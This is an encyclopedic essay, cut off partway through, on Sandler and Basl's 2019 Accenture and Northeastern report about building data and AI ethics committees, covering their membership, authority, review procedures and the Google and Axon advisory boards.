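# The 2019 Accenture and Northeastern University report on data and AI ethics committees

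## Origins of the report and its case for ethics committees

Sandler and Basl's *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (2019) is a guide for organizations that want to set up an ethics committee, a standing group that advises on or decides ethical questions about the organization's data and AI projects. Ronald Sandler and John Basl are philosophers at Northeastern University in Boston, where Sandler directs the Ethics Institute and Basl is one of its researchers. Accenture, a large consulting and technology services company, published the report. Sandler and Basl list the questions an organization has to answer before it can build a committee, about the committee's purpose, values, members, powers and procedures, and explain what depends on each answer. They do not recommend one form of committee.

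Sandler told Northeastern University's news service, in *Northeastern researchers team up with Accenture to offer a road map* (2019), that he and Basl had seen the need for committee oversight of data about a year earlier and that no good guidance existed. They decided to apply what they knew from other fields. Basl had taken a similar approach in an April 2019 essay with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, which The Next Web (2019) later reprinted. The essay proposed committees to oversee research that might produce conscious AI, modeled on animal care and stem cell committees.

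Steven Tiell, who was in charge of Responsible Innovation at Accenture Labs, handled Accenture's side of the collaboration. He said that clients in many industries kept raising the issue, and that Accenture wanted a framework to help companies ask the relevant questions early. Some later citations list Tiell as a third author, including those in *Beyond Fairness Metrics* (2021) and Forbes' *The Algorithm Made Me Do It* (2020). But the report lists Sandler and Basl under "Author Information" and Tiell as "Accenture Contact". *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics* (2021), a sequel that all three wrote, also credits the earlier report to Sandler and Basl alone, so Tiell was probably not an author.

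Sources differ on the release date. Accenture's web page for the report, *Building data and AI ethics committees* (2019), was dated 20 August 2019. Khalida Sarwari (2019) announced the report for Northeastern on 29 August. On 30 August, The Wall Street Journal's *How to Build an AI Ethics Committee* (2019) said the report was due out that day, a Friday. Accenture may have dated its page ahead of the public launch.

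### The problem and eight responses to it

By 2019 many organizations had published statements of their values on data and AI. Sandler and Basl observe that these organizations had little success applying the statements to their decisions and products. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) reported at least 84 such initiatives and was more critical, writing that most had produced vague principles with few specific recommendations.

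Sandler and Basl treat legal compliance as the minimum an organization owes people. They note that legal guidance lags well behind the technology, so employees often meet an ethical question before any adequate rule exists for it. They argue that organizations need ethical capacity, meaning the ability to notice such questions and deal with them. They expect this capacity to keep the trust of customers and staff, reduce the risks of data misuse, turn stated values into practice, and let organizations influence how others govern them.

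The commercial part of this case has little support. The report predicts that customers will most trust organizations with ethical capacity, but its only source for this is a publication by Accenture, which sells advice to such organizations. Seven of the report's eighteen notes, including that one, cite Accenture publications.

Sandler and Basl name eight ways to build the capacity:

- appoint a chief data or AI officer whose duties include ethics
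- convene a high-level ethics advisory group
- add privacy and ethics to the organization's assessments of risk and liability
- train employees and give them guidelines on responsible data practice
- create tools or incentives that encourage employees to flag doubtful uses of data
- certify data sources or audit AI systems against clear standards
- put people on project teams to represent legal, ethical and social perspectives
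- create an ethics committee that guides both data policy and concrete decisions

Sandler and Basl do not rank the eight, and an organization can combine them. For example, a chief ethics officer might chair the committee while some of its members train staff. The Ethics Institute's page on the underlying project, Basl and Sandler's *Data Ethics*, describes a comparison between review boards and other strategies, such as one built mainly on compliance and training. The report reduces this comparison to a brief remark that compliance, monitoring and enforcement alone are inadequate for questions that are still emerging.

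Sandler and Basl's example of a high-level advisory group is Google's external AI council, whose launch in March 2019 they cite in a note. Google dissolved the council about a week after forming it, according to a Verge article of 4 April listed in the references of *AI Ethics Needs Good Data* (2021). Sandler and Basl do not discuss the episode, although their notes include a Bloomberg headline from two days after the Verge article about the Google ethics board "With Actual Power". It would have made a useful case, since their readers also need to plan for a committee's survival.

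### Four committees from science and medicine

Sandler and Basl look for guidance to four kinds of committee with longer histories. In the United States, research on human subjects needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB) if it is federally regulated or funded. Institutional animal care and use committees (IACUCs) oversee research on animals, as the law requires for most work on vertebrates. Hospital ethics committees advise on policy, guide clinicians and consult with patients. Embryonic stem cell research oversight (ESCRO) committees, which no federal law requires, review work with human embryonic stem cells.

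Institutional review boards (IRBs) grew out of scandals over research on people. In the Tuskegee study, US government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. At Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, researchers deliberately infected children with hepatitis. Sandler and Basl note that in these cases researchers misled their subjects, chose them from vulnerable groups and exposed them to needless harm. Mittelstadt recounts that the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report, a statement of principles for research on people, were responses to Tuskegee and other abusive studies. US protections now rest on three values: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. These values are so broad, and studies so varied, that lawmakers could not write a rule for every case. They left the judgment to IRBs,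 which must approve any study under their authority before it begins.

ESCRO committees interest Sandler and Basl because they arose without such a law. In 2001 the US government restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research but issued no rules on the distinctive ethical questions the research raised, and privately funded work continued. The National Academies, private nonprofit institutions that advise on science policy, responded by publishing *Guidelines for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2005), which they modeled on the self-regulation of recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. They asked every institution doing the research, however it was funded, to create a committee to review proposals, check compliance, keep a register of cell lines and help educate investigators.

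Many institutions did. By early 2007 Rockefeller University, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Weill Cornell were sharing one committee, and the National Academies (2007) then wrote this arrangement into amended guidelines. But King and Perrin (2014), in *Ethical issues in stem cell research and therapy*, found that other institutions relied on their IRBs or animal committees, and that some writers had begun to ask whether specialized committees were still necessary.

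Embryonic stem cell research oversight (ESCRO) committees are a precedent for ethics committees without a federal mandate, though they were less voluntary than they seem. In *Guidelines Released for Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2005), the National Academies called on private funders, journals and professional societies to require adherence. *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research* explains that California's stem cell agency required an oversight committee at each institution for the research the agency funded. ESCRO committees also started with detailed rules to apply, including a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in culture. A company that sets up an AI ethics committee on its own has no funder or journal requiring it to comply, and it has to write most of the rules itself.

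### The argument from analogy

Sandler and Basl do not lay out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to this:

1. Ethics committees have worked well in research and medicine.
2. Data and AI raise questions of a similar kind: new, poorly specified, and too broad for any one expert.
3. Therefore a well-designed committee can help an organization handle its data and AI responsibly.

The report asserts that research committees have been successful but offers little evidence. Its notes cite the history and rules of these bodies rather than studies of their results, which are hard to do. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers the two agencies that oversee about 2,300 American boards. The agencies check whether boards follow the regulations, but they had not assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people, partly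 because nobody had a validated way to measure it. By June 2024 the agencies had formed a working group on the problem, and GAO still considered its recommendation only partly addressed.

Observers of IRB meetings have found some worrying gaps. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. Among studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways of reducing it. Different boards also apply the same guidelines differently, according to several studies collected in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*. However, surveys cited in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader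 Impact Requirements* (2021) suggest that people generally see IRBs as useful and necessary despite the complaints. These findings don't show that IRBs fail, but they support a weaker premise than Sandler and Basl's, namely that institutions can run such committees on a large scale for decades and that people tend to think them worth having.

Sandler and Basl compare AI to research because both require people to apply broad values to particular cases, and this is where the likeness is strongest. A bank committed to "fairness" still has to work out what that means for a loan model, just as a doctor committed to "respect for persons" has to work out what to put on a consent form. This takes technical, legal and ethical knowledge that one person rarely has.

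But research committees have a good deal of help with this work. Sandler and Basl concede that in human and animal research the standards of judgment are "largely provided by law", while data and AI have no adequate legal standards. Mittelstadt argues that, compared with medicine, AI development lacks a common aim, duties of loyalty to the people it affects, a shared professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal accountability. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get well, whereas a developer, an employer and a person whom the system scores may want different things, and the developer's firm owes its first duty to shareholders. Mittelstadt criticizes the reliance on principles, not committees as such, and he credits ethics review committees with helping to make principles work in medicine. But those committees worked alongside licensing,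 professional bodies and sanctions, and an AI committee would lack most of these.

The harms differ too. An IRB looks at what a study does to its subjects. *ESR* (2021) points out that, under most current readings of the federal rules, harm to society falls outside an IRB's remit, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) adds that IRBs do not review later uses of the findings. This narrow scope also came up in the interviews for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley et al., 2024). Most of the harm from a hiring or lending system comes from its later use, so an AI committee modelled closely on an IRB would miss much of what it was meant to catch.

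Sandler and Basl would accept much of this. They say that no single analog is perfect, and they treat the immaturity of the field as a reason for having committees, because a group with varied expertise can develop the missing standards, build up precedents and remember what it has learned. The reply has some force, but it gives an AI committee more to do than an IRB, which mostly applies standards that others wrote. The AI committee has to write its standards as well as apply them, inside the organization whose projects it is judging.

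Sandler and Basl also acknowledge that no data or AI ethics committee yet had an established record of working well, so there were no success stories to copy. Similar bodies did exist, according to *Human participants in AI research* (2023). Microsoft Research had run an ethics review program since 2013, and DeepMind set up a review committee in 2019. Six years of reviews at Microsoft might have made a case study, even if nobody had measured the results. Without one, Sandler and Basl can only draw a modest conclusion, and they call a committee a "potentially valuable component" of responsible practice. Their claim also depends heavily on the words "well-designed". If a committee fails, a defender can always reply that its design was poor, so the claim is hard to test until someone says in advance which designs ought to succeed.

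### Shaping governance, and the charge of ethics washing

One reason Sandler and Basl give for building ethical capacity is that it can help organizations shape good governance "rather than inviting strict oversight". A company that acts early may get a say in the rules or avoid the harshest of them. Grant, in *Stem Cell Rules Tackle Human Embryo Editing*, saw a similar motive when the International Society for Stem Cell Research called on institutions to create oversight committees for embryo research. Grant read the call as an attempt to get ahead of federal restrictions on genome editing.

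This selling point for executives comes close to confirming what critics of corporate ethics suspect. Mittelstadt reports the view that industry's ethics initiatives are virtue signalling meant to delay regulation, finds that view "difficult to dismiss", and adds that corporate promises give policymakers a reason not to legislate. The usual name for this worry is ethics washing, the appearance of ethics without its substance. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) applies the label when ethics improves a company's reputation but places no binding limit on the company's conduct.

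In *Why business adoption of quantum and AI technology must be ethical*, Hoffmann and Flöther (2024) warn about "ethics by committee", in which a company assembles experts to write guidelines that its decision-makers then ignore. They think the risk is greatest when too many members come from industry and have an interest in keeping goals vague and avoiding regulation. They recommend stating clearly how and on what grounds the committee decides, holding reviews afterward, and empowering the committee.

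Two years after the 2019 report, Basl and colleagues used the phrase "ethics washing" for principles that never reach practice. The report doesn't use the phrase, but it does answer the charge. Sandler and Basl insist that a committee will be effective only with adequate resources, sufficient power, a clear charge, a thoughtful design and a suitable place in the organization. A committee that met those conditions would be expensive and inconvenient for a company that only wanted to appear concerned. But they let the organization decide how much power is sufficient, and their options include a committee that people consult only if they wish and whose findings are not binding, so a company could work through every question in the report and still end up with a committee that cannot stop anything.

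In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes. He argues that competition can weaken ethical oversight even when it stays formally in place: release schedules leave less time for review, concerns don't reach anyone who could act on them, and responsibility is split across legal, policy and product teams. A comparison based on these sources cannot show how much of the decline competition caused. But if Frimpong is even partly right, a company that founds its committee in good faith, with money and real authority, might still lose the benefit a few product cycles later without ever deciding to.

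## The values a committee applies and the people who sit on it

An AI ethics committee has to write many of its own standards, so *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* organizes them into three layers. Foundational values are the basic ethical commitments the committee exists to protect, such as autonomy or justice. Core principles are general norms that serve those values, such as informed consent. Substantive content specifies what a principle requires in a particular kind of case. Sandler and Basl group this last layer with "deliberative resources", meaning the precedents, case studies and tools that help a committee decide.

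The report's example is a financial services company that starts from the value of justice or fairness. From this value it derives the principle that it should not treat people differently because of irrelevant features, such as their names or neighborhoods. It applies this principle in part by telling applicants, in a standard and accessible format, which factors decided their case.

Each step involves a choice. A borrower's neighborhood may help predict repayment, so a lender that calls it irrelevant is making an ethical judgment and not only a statistical one. A list of the factors in a decision helps to enforce the rule but isn't enough, because an applicant who learns that her income and credit history decided her case still can't tell whether someone with the same record and a different address got the loan. Finding that out requires comparing many decisions.

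### How values settle what a principle requires

Sandler and Basl treat privacy and transparency as serving foundational values, though many people would call both foundational themselves. In their view, privacy matters because control over information about oneself supports autonomy and protects people from harm and discrimination. Transparency and explainability matter, in some contexts, because they promote autonomy, respect for persons and fair procedures. Sandler and Basl do not defend this view, and a hard case for it is a person whom someone secretly watches but never harms. They would have to say that the watching still interferes with that person's autonomy.

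A committee can use the distinction without settling the philosophical questions behind it. Deleting names from a dataset may satisfy a privacy rule and still let a company turn away everyone from a poor district. A committee that has only the rule may miss this problem, which it would notice if it knew why privacy matters.

Sandler and Basl suggest that organizations might prioritize different values, such as beneficence and justice at a medical organization, child welfare and parental rights at a family services agency, and fairness, fiduciary obligations and "risk minimization" at a financial institution. Including risk minimization is worrying because they don't say whose risk they mean. Minimizing a bank's own losses is a business aim, and if the bank's committee treats it as a foundational value, the committee can approve on ethical grounds whatever the bank already wanted to do.

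Sandler and Basl take their fullest example from medicine. Informed consent serves patient autonomy and respect for persons, and it usually has three conditions: patients receive clear, accurate and relevant information, they understand it, and they decide without pressure or coercion. Somebody still has to decide how much to disclose, what counts as understanding, and how a doctor can offer a professional opinion without pushing the patient toward a choice.

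Settling these questions often requires consulting the underlying values. In an emergency, respect for a patient's life often justifies life-saving treatment without consent. But if the patient has left a legitimate advance directive refusing the treatment, respect for autonomy may take precedence. The rule "get consent" alone cannot explain why emergencies are an exception or why a directive can limit that exception.

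However, a list of values doesn't establish which should take priority when they conflict. Sandler and Basl write only that autonomy "may" take priority, and medicine has had a long time to work out when it does. Basl and colleagues point out in their 2021 report that medicine adopted informed consent decades ago and is still refining it. A committee weighing customers' autonomy against, say, fraud prevention starts without that experience.

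Explainability needs the same treatment. Sandler and Basl describe it as a norm that a firm must adequately give people the reasons for decisions about them. Before the norm can guide a decision, the firm has to answer several questions:

- Does an explanation have to be a narrative, or will a set of factors or a set of similar cases do?
- Can people discuss the decision with someone if they don't understand it or think it is mistaken?
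- Does the explanation have to make sense to anyone, or only to people with some background knowledge or a certain command of the language?
- Do the standards vary with the context, the stakes or the type of decision?

Sandler and Basl leave the answers to the committee. They accept that no committee can develop all the resources it needs alone, and they hope committees will share what they learn with each other and with researchers and policymakers.

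### Justice and explainability in the 2021 report

The 2021 report *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics*, published by the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, examines two of these concepts in more detail. Basl and colleagues ground justice in the equal worth and political standing of all people. They describe many principles that serve it, some concerning procedures and others concerning outcomes or how a system represents people. They advise organizations to ask which principles fit the setting rather than look for the one correct principle.

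The Accenture and Northeastern report compares a private lender with a public agency that provides social services. The lender must at least avoid discrimination and give people equal treatment and access. It might encourage applications from diverse communities, explain its refusals and take part in regular audits, which would help because a single applicant cannot compare their treatment with that of others. If the lender has a history of discrimination, justice may also require it to repair the harm. The agency has a public mission to benefit certain groups, so it might presume that people are eligible, seek out those who have not applied, help people through the process and offer an appeal.

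These cases are hypothetical and simplified, and some differences between them look arbitrary. Basl and colleagues list an appeal among the agency's measures but not the lender's, although a borrower wrongly refused a loan has much the same reason to want one.

Their discussion of COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, makes a stronger case for choosing principles with care. COMPAS was about equally accurate for Black and white people, but it overpredicted reoffending by Black people and underpredicted it by white people. To see how both can be true, suppose a system assesses two groups of 100 people, half of whom reoffend in each group, and makes 20 mistakes per group. In the first group 15 of the mistakes are false alarms, and in the second 5 are. The system is 80% accurate for both groups, but people who would not reoffend have a 30% chance of a false alarm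 in the first group and a 10% chance in the second.

Basl and colleagues think that the overprediction matters more for justice here than the equal accuracy. They add that a system often cannot satisfy several kinds of parity at once, so a committee that asks for "fairness" without saying which kind leaves the choice to the engineers. They also argue that justice may sometimes rule out an algorithm, even a more accurate one. For example, it might require trial by jury even if a machine could better tell the guilty from the innocent.

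The report distinguishes four transparency commitments that people tend to confuse. Interpretability means experts can work out how a system turns inputs into outputs. Explainability means the organization can give people an explanation they can understand as justifying the decision. Justified opacity means the organization defends its use of a system nobody can interpret, perhaps because it is much more accurate than the alternatives. Auditability means someone can check a selection of decisions afterward.

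The right commitment depends on why transparency matters in each case. Scientists who use an algorithm to discover drugs may want interpretability, because the patterns it finds could teach them something. For a low-risk diagnostic tool, good evidence of accuracy and regular audits may be enough. A lending system needs both interpretability and explainability. Interpretability lets the lender check that the system complies with the law, and explainability lets applicants see that the lender had good reasons and treated them with respect.

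This answers some of the 2019 report's questions. A lender can conclude that a technical account of its model is not enough, since knowing how a system reached a result doesn't always justify the result. But the lender still has to decide how much detail to give and how well an applicant must understand the explanation.

Basl's later work suggests that even a good explanation may not be enough. In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023), Grant, Behrends and Basl observe that there is no widely accepted account of why transparent systems are morally better than opaque ones. They propose that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. They treat such a violation as a strong reason not to use an opaque system. If they are right, a committee reviewing a loan model should ask whether the bank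 gave the applicant proper consideration, as well as whether its refusal letter was clear.

### Who sits on the committee

Answering such questions takes several kinds of knowledge, and Sandler and Basl expect a committee to need five types of member:

- technical experts, who understand the systems under review and make sure that the other members understand them too
- ethical experts, who explain values and principles, guide the analysis and bring in comparable cases from fields such as research ethics and business ethics
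- legal experts, who check compliance and identify where the law is missing, inadequate or ambiguous
- subject-matter experts, such as clinicians or social service case workers, who know how a new system will change current practice and whom it will empower or disempower
- citizen participants, who raise public concerns and help to counter bias and conflicts of interest

Sandler and Basl are less firm about citizens than about the experts, writing that organizations "may wish" to include citizens in some cases. Two years later, Basl and colleagues called it crucial that the communities most affected help identify which principles of justice apply. An organization could do this by consulting those communities without giving them committee seats, but it could no longer treat public input as optional.

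Sandler and Basl describe a hypothetical committee on data use with nine roles: a data scientist, a project manager, an information ethicist, a social scientist, a subject-matter specialist, an internal lawyer or other representative of the organization, an expert on the General Data Protection Regulation (the European Union's privacy law), a consumer or client advocate, and a community representative. Members should know their committee's field, so a health care committee would need a different advocate and ethicist from a bank's.

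The report does not recommend nine members as a standard size. A small organization might have fewer members, consult outside experts more often and let one person fill two roles. The report suggests that the citizen representative could also serve as the ethics expert. This would save a seat, but a professional ethicist may not represent the public well, and the committee would lose one of the few members likely to see a product as its users do.

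A very large organization might have several committees for different areas, with a further committee above them, perhaps made up of their members. The upper committee would check quality, make sure the committees apply principles consistently, and develop shared procedures. This could stop a bank's lending and marketing committees from adopting different ideas of what makes a feature "relevant". But if the upper committee's members all come from the committees below, it will probably share their blind spots. Sandler and Basl also mention a cheaper alternative, relying on the review process and sharing information.

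### Safeguards for independence

An organization that appoints its own committee can fill it with people who will not object. Sandler and Basl note that bias and conflicts of interest may be unintentional, and they suggest three protections: a member from outside the organization, a ban on retaliation against members for their decisions, and some form of anonymity. They also want clear rules on how members join, how long they serve and how the organization can remove them, but they don't specify what those rules should be.

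The idea of including an outside member comes from research oversight. The Food and Drug Administration's rules require institutional review boards (IRBs) to have at least five members. At least one must be unaffiliated with the institution and have no immediate family member who is affiliated with it.

In practice this has been a weak counterweight. In *Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform* (1998), the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported that boards of 15 to 20 or more members commonly had only one or two from outside. In 2001 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a presidential commission, added that a board could approve a study with no outside member present.

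The commission proposed that outsiders, nonscientists and people who represent research participants should together make up at least a quarter of each board, with each category present at every meeting. A board of 20 would need five such members, but only one would have to come from outside the institution, because nonscientists employed by the institution also count.

Members who are formally independent can also have little independence in practice. For *Institutional Review Board Community Members* (2012), Klitzman interviewed 46 leaders and members of IRBs at 34 institutions. One "community member" had previously been her board's administrator and chair, and now worked for a company whose research the board reviewed. Institutions often found such members by word of mouth and gave them little training. Klitzman also cites a survey of 32 outside and nonscientist members, 88% of whom had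 at times felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists. Yet some boards gave these members' opinions extra weight, and one would postpone a study if its consent form was unclear. Most of Klitzman's interviewees ran the boards, so they may have overestimated how welcome outsiders felt.

One outside member is probably too few for a company's committee. That person can ask awkward questions but, without a veto, will lose any vote that divides insiders from outsiders, and the company can pick someone more agreeable next time. Two or three would feel less isolated but would still depend on the company for their seats. To make them more independent, the company could let an outside body nominate them, give them fixed terms and allow removal only for stated reasons. It could also pay them reasonably, which the National Bioethics Advisory Commission thought would strengthen their role. However,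 suitable people are hard to find, and outsiders know less about the company's systems.

A ban on retaliation matters most to the employees on the committee, whose careers could suffer. Managers could easily evade it, because they rarely give the real reason for denying someone a promotion. The ban would be more effective if someone outside the member's chain of command heard complaints. Sandler and Basl also omit a simpler protection found in the federal rules, which bar IRB members from taking part in the review of a project in which they have a conflicting interest, except to provide information. Their hypothetical committee includes a project manager, so it would need a rule like this.

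Anonymity is less secure on a small committee. Sandler and Basl suggest that one member could report every decision while individual votes and comments stay anonymous. But if the committee has only one data scientist, people will soon work out who made a detailed objection to the training data. Secret votes protect members who give in to a manager as well as those who resist, since nobody can ask either to explain their vote.

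Sandler and Basl also see a difficulty in deciding what to publish. Openness about the committee's authority, its use and its results can build trust, but they want its deliberations and findings to be confidential enough to protect members. A company could meet much of both demands by publishing each decision and its reasons without names and keeping the discussion private. It would have to commit to this before it knew the results, because otherwise it could publish the favorable findings and cite the protection of members as its reason for withholding the rest.

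## A committee's authority and how it reviews a project

Even a committee with well-chosen members and clear values can achieve little if projects never reach it or managers ignore its findings. *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* distinguishes four choices that affect how much a committee can achieve: where it sits in the organization, what it covers, whether teams must consult it, and whether it can stop a project.

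A committee can belong to one department or stand outside all of them. Sandler and Basl don't recommend where to place it, but the choice affects its independence. A committee inside a bank's lending division would know the products well, but it would probably report to someone with lending targets. The organization also has to decide how senior the committee is, whom it reports to and who oversees its work. An organization too small to staff a committee can consult outside experts instead.

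The organization can define the committee's purview by sector (health care), by technology (facial recognition) or by activity (sharing data with outsiders, or using data for a new purpose). Sandler and Basl suggest that in some areas every new project might need at least a consultation. Their examples are facial recognition, information about minors, genetic or medical data, and AI decisions about who is eligible for a service, a benefit or a financial product. They presume that supply chain management and gathering feedback to improve a product raise less concern. Teams in those areas might skip review but could still request it if they had concerns.

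Exempting a whole business function is risky, however. Sandler and Basl suggest that projects to "reduce loss and waste" inside the organization might not warrant oversight, but reducing loss in a warehouse can mean using software to identify employees who are stealing. A safer exemption would not cover any project that makes decisions about particular people.

Research committees can prevent a study, monitor it and halt it. A data or AI committee with similar powers might authorize a large data-sharing system before anyone builds it, or assess a major product launch and then monitor it. Sandler and Basl think this much power may suit only sensitive projects with wide effects, and may be burdensome and inefficient elsewhere. A weaker committee could write reports for developers to consider, or require them to watch for problems during the work.

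Sandler and Basl describe a spectrum that runs from voluntary consultation with non-binding findings to required consultation with the power to halt a launch. An organization can also combine features of both. A bank could require every lending team to consult the committee but leave the teams free to reject its advice. Voluntary consultation with binding findings would work badly, because any team that expected an unfavorable finding would avoid the committee.

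### A lending system under review

Sandler and Basl include a flowchart showing how a committee that only advises might review a project. Suppose a bank's loan officers now decide applications for small personal loans, and the bank wants a model to decide them instead.

The project team first assesses its own proposal, chooses between expedited and full review, and writes a protocol, which is a detailed description of the project. A team building a model for a bank's loan decisions should choose full review, because those decisions concern eligibility for a financial product. But the team also wants to launch on time, so it might describe the model as an update to the bank's existing credit score and ask for expedited review.

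In an expedited review, one member or a small group checks the proposal. They can confirm that it raises no significant ethical issues, which ends the process, or refer it to the full committee. The procedure comes from animal research, where scientists can indicate that a study will not involve significant pain or suffering. It saves time on routine projects and lets the committee correct a team that has underestimated the ethical issues in its own project. Here the reviewer should notice that the "update" removes the loan officer and refer the proposal to the full committee.

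The full committee can then ask for clarifications, such as whether the model uses applicants' addresses, or how the team tested it on people the bank used to turn away, since the bank never learned whether they would have repaid. If the answers satisfy the committee, it reports that the project raises no substantial ethical issues. Otherwise it describes the issues it found in an Ethical Issues Profile. For this model, the profile might warn that addresses closely track ethnicity and that refused applicants have nobody to contact about a mistake. The team can still launch the model immediately, without changing anything.

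If the bank needs the committee's approval, the committee can instead clear the model, clear it on condition that the team deals with certain issues, or ask for changes and a second review. For example, it might clear the model once the team has removed addresses and set up a way to contest refusals.

Sandler and Basl do not include a final refusal among these outcomes. They describe halting a launch "until the ethical issues identified are satisfactorily addressed", which assumes that the team can fix the problem. But two years later they and Tiell argued that justice may sometimes rule out an algorithm altogether. A committee that decided this about a project would need a way to end it, or the team could keep resubmitting slightly different versions. Someone also needs to check that a team given conditional clearance has met the conditions, but the flowchart has no step for this.

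### What the team submits

A research protocol covers matters such as the number of subjects, the consent procedure and a justification of the experiment in lay terms. Sandler and Basl think protocols are useful when a committee must authorize the work, and that a presentation followed by questions may suit a consulting committee better. For projects whose main ethical issues concern data, the bank's guidelines might require teams to explain:

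- how they collect the data
- how they store and protect the data
- how they manage sensitive data and, where it applies, make data anonymous
- exactly what they will use the data for
- who will have access
- what prevents anyone from using the data in another project without review

A team could answer all of this fully and still tell the committee almost nothing about how its loan model treats people. The bank would also need to ask what the error rates are for each group, what reasons applicants will receive, and when an employee can overrule the model.

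The early experience of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, supports asking for written material even when a committee only advises. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes meetings in which company presentations left little time for discussion. Axon then began sending briefings and short videos in advance so that members could use the meetings for questions.

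### Five standards of judgment

Sandler and Basl offer five possible standards for judging a project, which they call illustrative:

- whether it advances the organization's aims and foundational values enough to justify the risks and costs to the organization and society
- whether it is likely to violate a hard constraint, such as a legal requirement or a fundamental commitment of the organization
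- whether an impartial citizen would judge that the organization had done due diligence in considering the ethical implications
- whether the organization could get the same benefits in a way that fits its values better, without significant extra burden or cost
- whether the risk to its reputation could be large enough to damage the brand

The same loan model can pass one standard and fail another. Suppose that removing addresses would raise the bank's default rate from 4.0% to 4.1%. The bank might pass the first standard with addresses included, because cheaper credit benefits many customers. It would probably fail the fourth, because it could get nearly the same benefit more fairly without them. The impartial citizen might be satisfied either way, because that standard concerns how carefully the bank considered the matter, and a bank can carefully study a harmful product and still decide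 to sell it.

Reputation is the weakest ethical standard of the five. A company may harm people whom journalists rarely notice without ever damaging its brand, and a fair policy can be unpopular. A committee can reasonably warn managers about bad publicity, but it should keep that warning separate from its ethical judgment.

Sandler and Basl do not rank the standards. It would make sense to check the hard constraints first, because otherwise a committee could decide that an illegal project's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

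### Votes, dissent and deadlines

Members will sometimes disagree, so Sandler and Basl want the organization to settle its voting rules in advance. These include the quorum (the number of members who must attend for a vote to count), the share of votes needed to approve a project, and whether anyone can veto it.

If a nine-member committee must approve every launch, and approval takes a quorum of five and a majority of those present, three votes can clear the loan model. The data scientist, the project manager and the bank's own lawyer could outvote a consumer advocate and a community representative while four members are away. If the rule instead requires six votes, a meeting of five cannot clear any project, and a meeting of six must be unanimous. Each absence then has the same effect as a vote against.

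Schuett and colleagues warn in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that a quorum or majority set too high could bias a board toward inaction. If a project needs the committee's approval to launch, failing to reach the required votes stops it, but if the project can launch unless the committee objects, the same failure lets it go ahead. A bank could therefore give its committee a veto but leave it with little power by requiring eight of nine votes to use it.

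Advisory committees also need rules for disagreement. They can issue one report or allow dissenting ones. A single report is easier to act on, but it may hide a close split or reduce a serious objection to a vague sentence. Dissenting reports let managers see how much the members disagree and why, although a manager who has already decided can pick the report that supports the decision. On balance, dissent seems worth publishing inside the organization, especially when the committee has no binding vote and can influence a decision only through its reasons.

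Sandler and Basl say the organization should specify how much notice the committee gets, how often it meets and how long a review may take. They suggest no figures and do not discuss what happens when the committee misses its deadline. If the project then counts as approved, the organization can clear its own projects by understaffing the committee. If it counts as blocked, teams will see the committee as a source of delay and look for ways around it. A fair compromise would be to let the committee extend the deadline once if it gives a written reason.

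A company must also decide when the committee reviews a project. Sandler and Basl list several options, including the start of a project, just before implementation, and collaboration throughout the design. The Axon AI Ethics Board strongly favored early involvement, preferably before design began, because changes become too expensive later. At that stage, though, a committee has only a plan to review. The bank's committee could object to the use of addresses at the start, but it would need a second review before launch to see the error rates.

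### Auditing the committee

Sandler and Basl suggest three ways to audit a committee. Outsiders can observe its meetings, outside experts can evaluate its procedures and decisions, or auditors can submit test cases.

Observers can see whether a dominant member silences the rest, but people behave better when they are watched. Experts who read the files can compare many decisions and find inconsistent ones. Only test cases show directly whether the committee notices problems. For example, an auditor could submit a loan model that omits applicants' addresses but includes their nearest branch, which reveals much the same information, and see whether anyone objects. A company that used test cases regularly could learn how well its committee works. The agencies that oversee American research boards have not measured how well those boards work.

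All three methods cover only what reaches the committee. If a team wrongly decides that its project needs no review, neither the committee nor the auditor sees it. The audit should also include a sample of projects that skipped review.

### Two advisory bodies that failed

The endnotes of the 2019 report cite two real bodies, at Google and Axon, that gave advice and could not block a product.

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. According to Walker (2019) in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, its eight members were to consider difficult questions such as facial recognition, meet four times that year starting in April, and publish a summary of their discussions. Google ended the council on 4 April, so it probably never met. The Accenture report came out nearly five months later. MIT Technology Review's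 *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* traces the controversy over the council to Google's choice of Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as a member.

Google's council failed mainly because of who was appointed to it. It closed before it gave any advice that Google could ignore, and a power to block products would not have made its membership less controversial. But the episode shows how easily a company can close a body it created, whatever powers it has granted.

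The Axon case is a better test, because that board worked for about four years and had some success. Axon set it up in 2018 to advise on AI-powered policing technology, "not to formally approve particular products". The company's operating principles promised the board a chance to discuss ethically risky technology before launch, but Axon did not have to follow the board's advice.

At first, Axon acted on its AI ethics board's advice. The board's first report advised against face recognition on body cameras, and The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) credits the board's work with prompting Axon to ban it. Axon also disconnected a feature for collecting evidence from social media after members raised concerns about privacy, fake videos and over-policing, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. The Policing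 Project is a center at New York University's law school that staffed the board.

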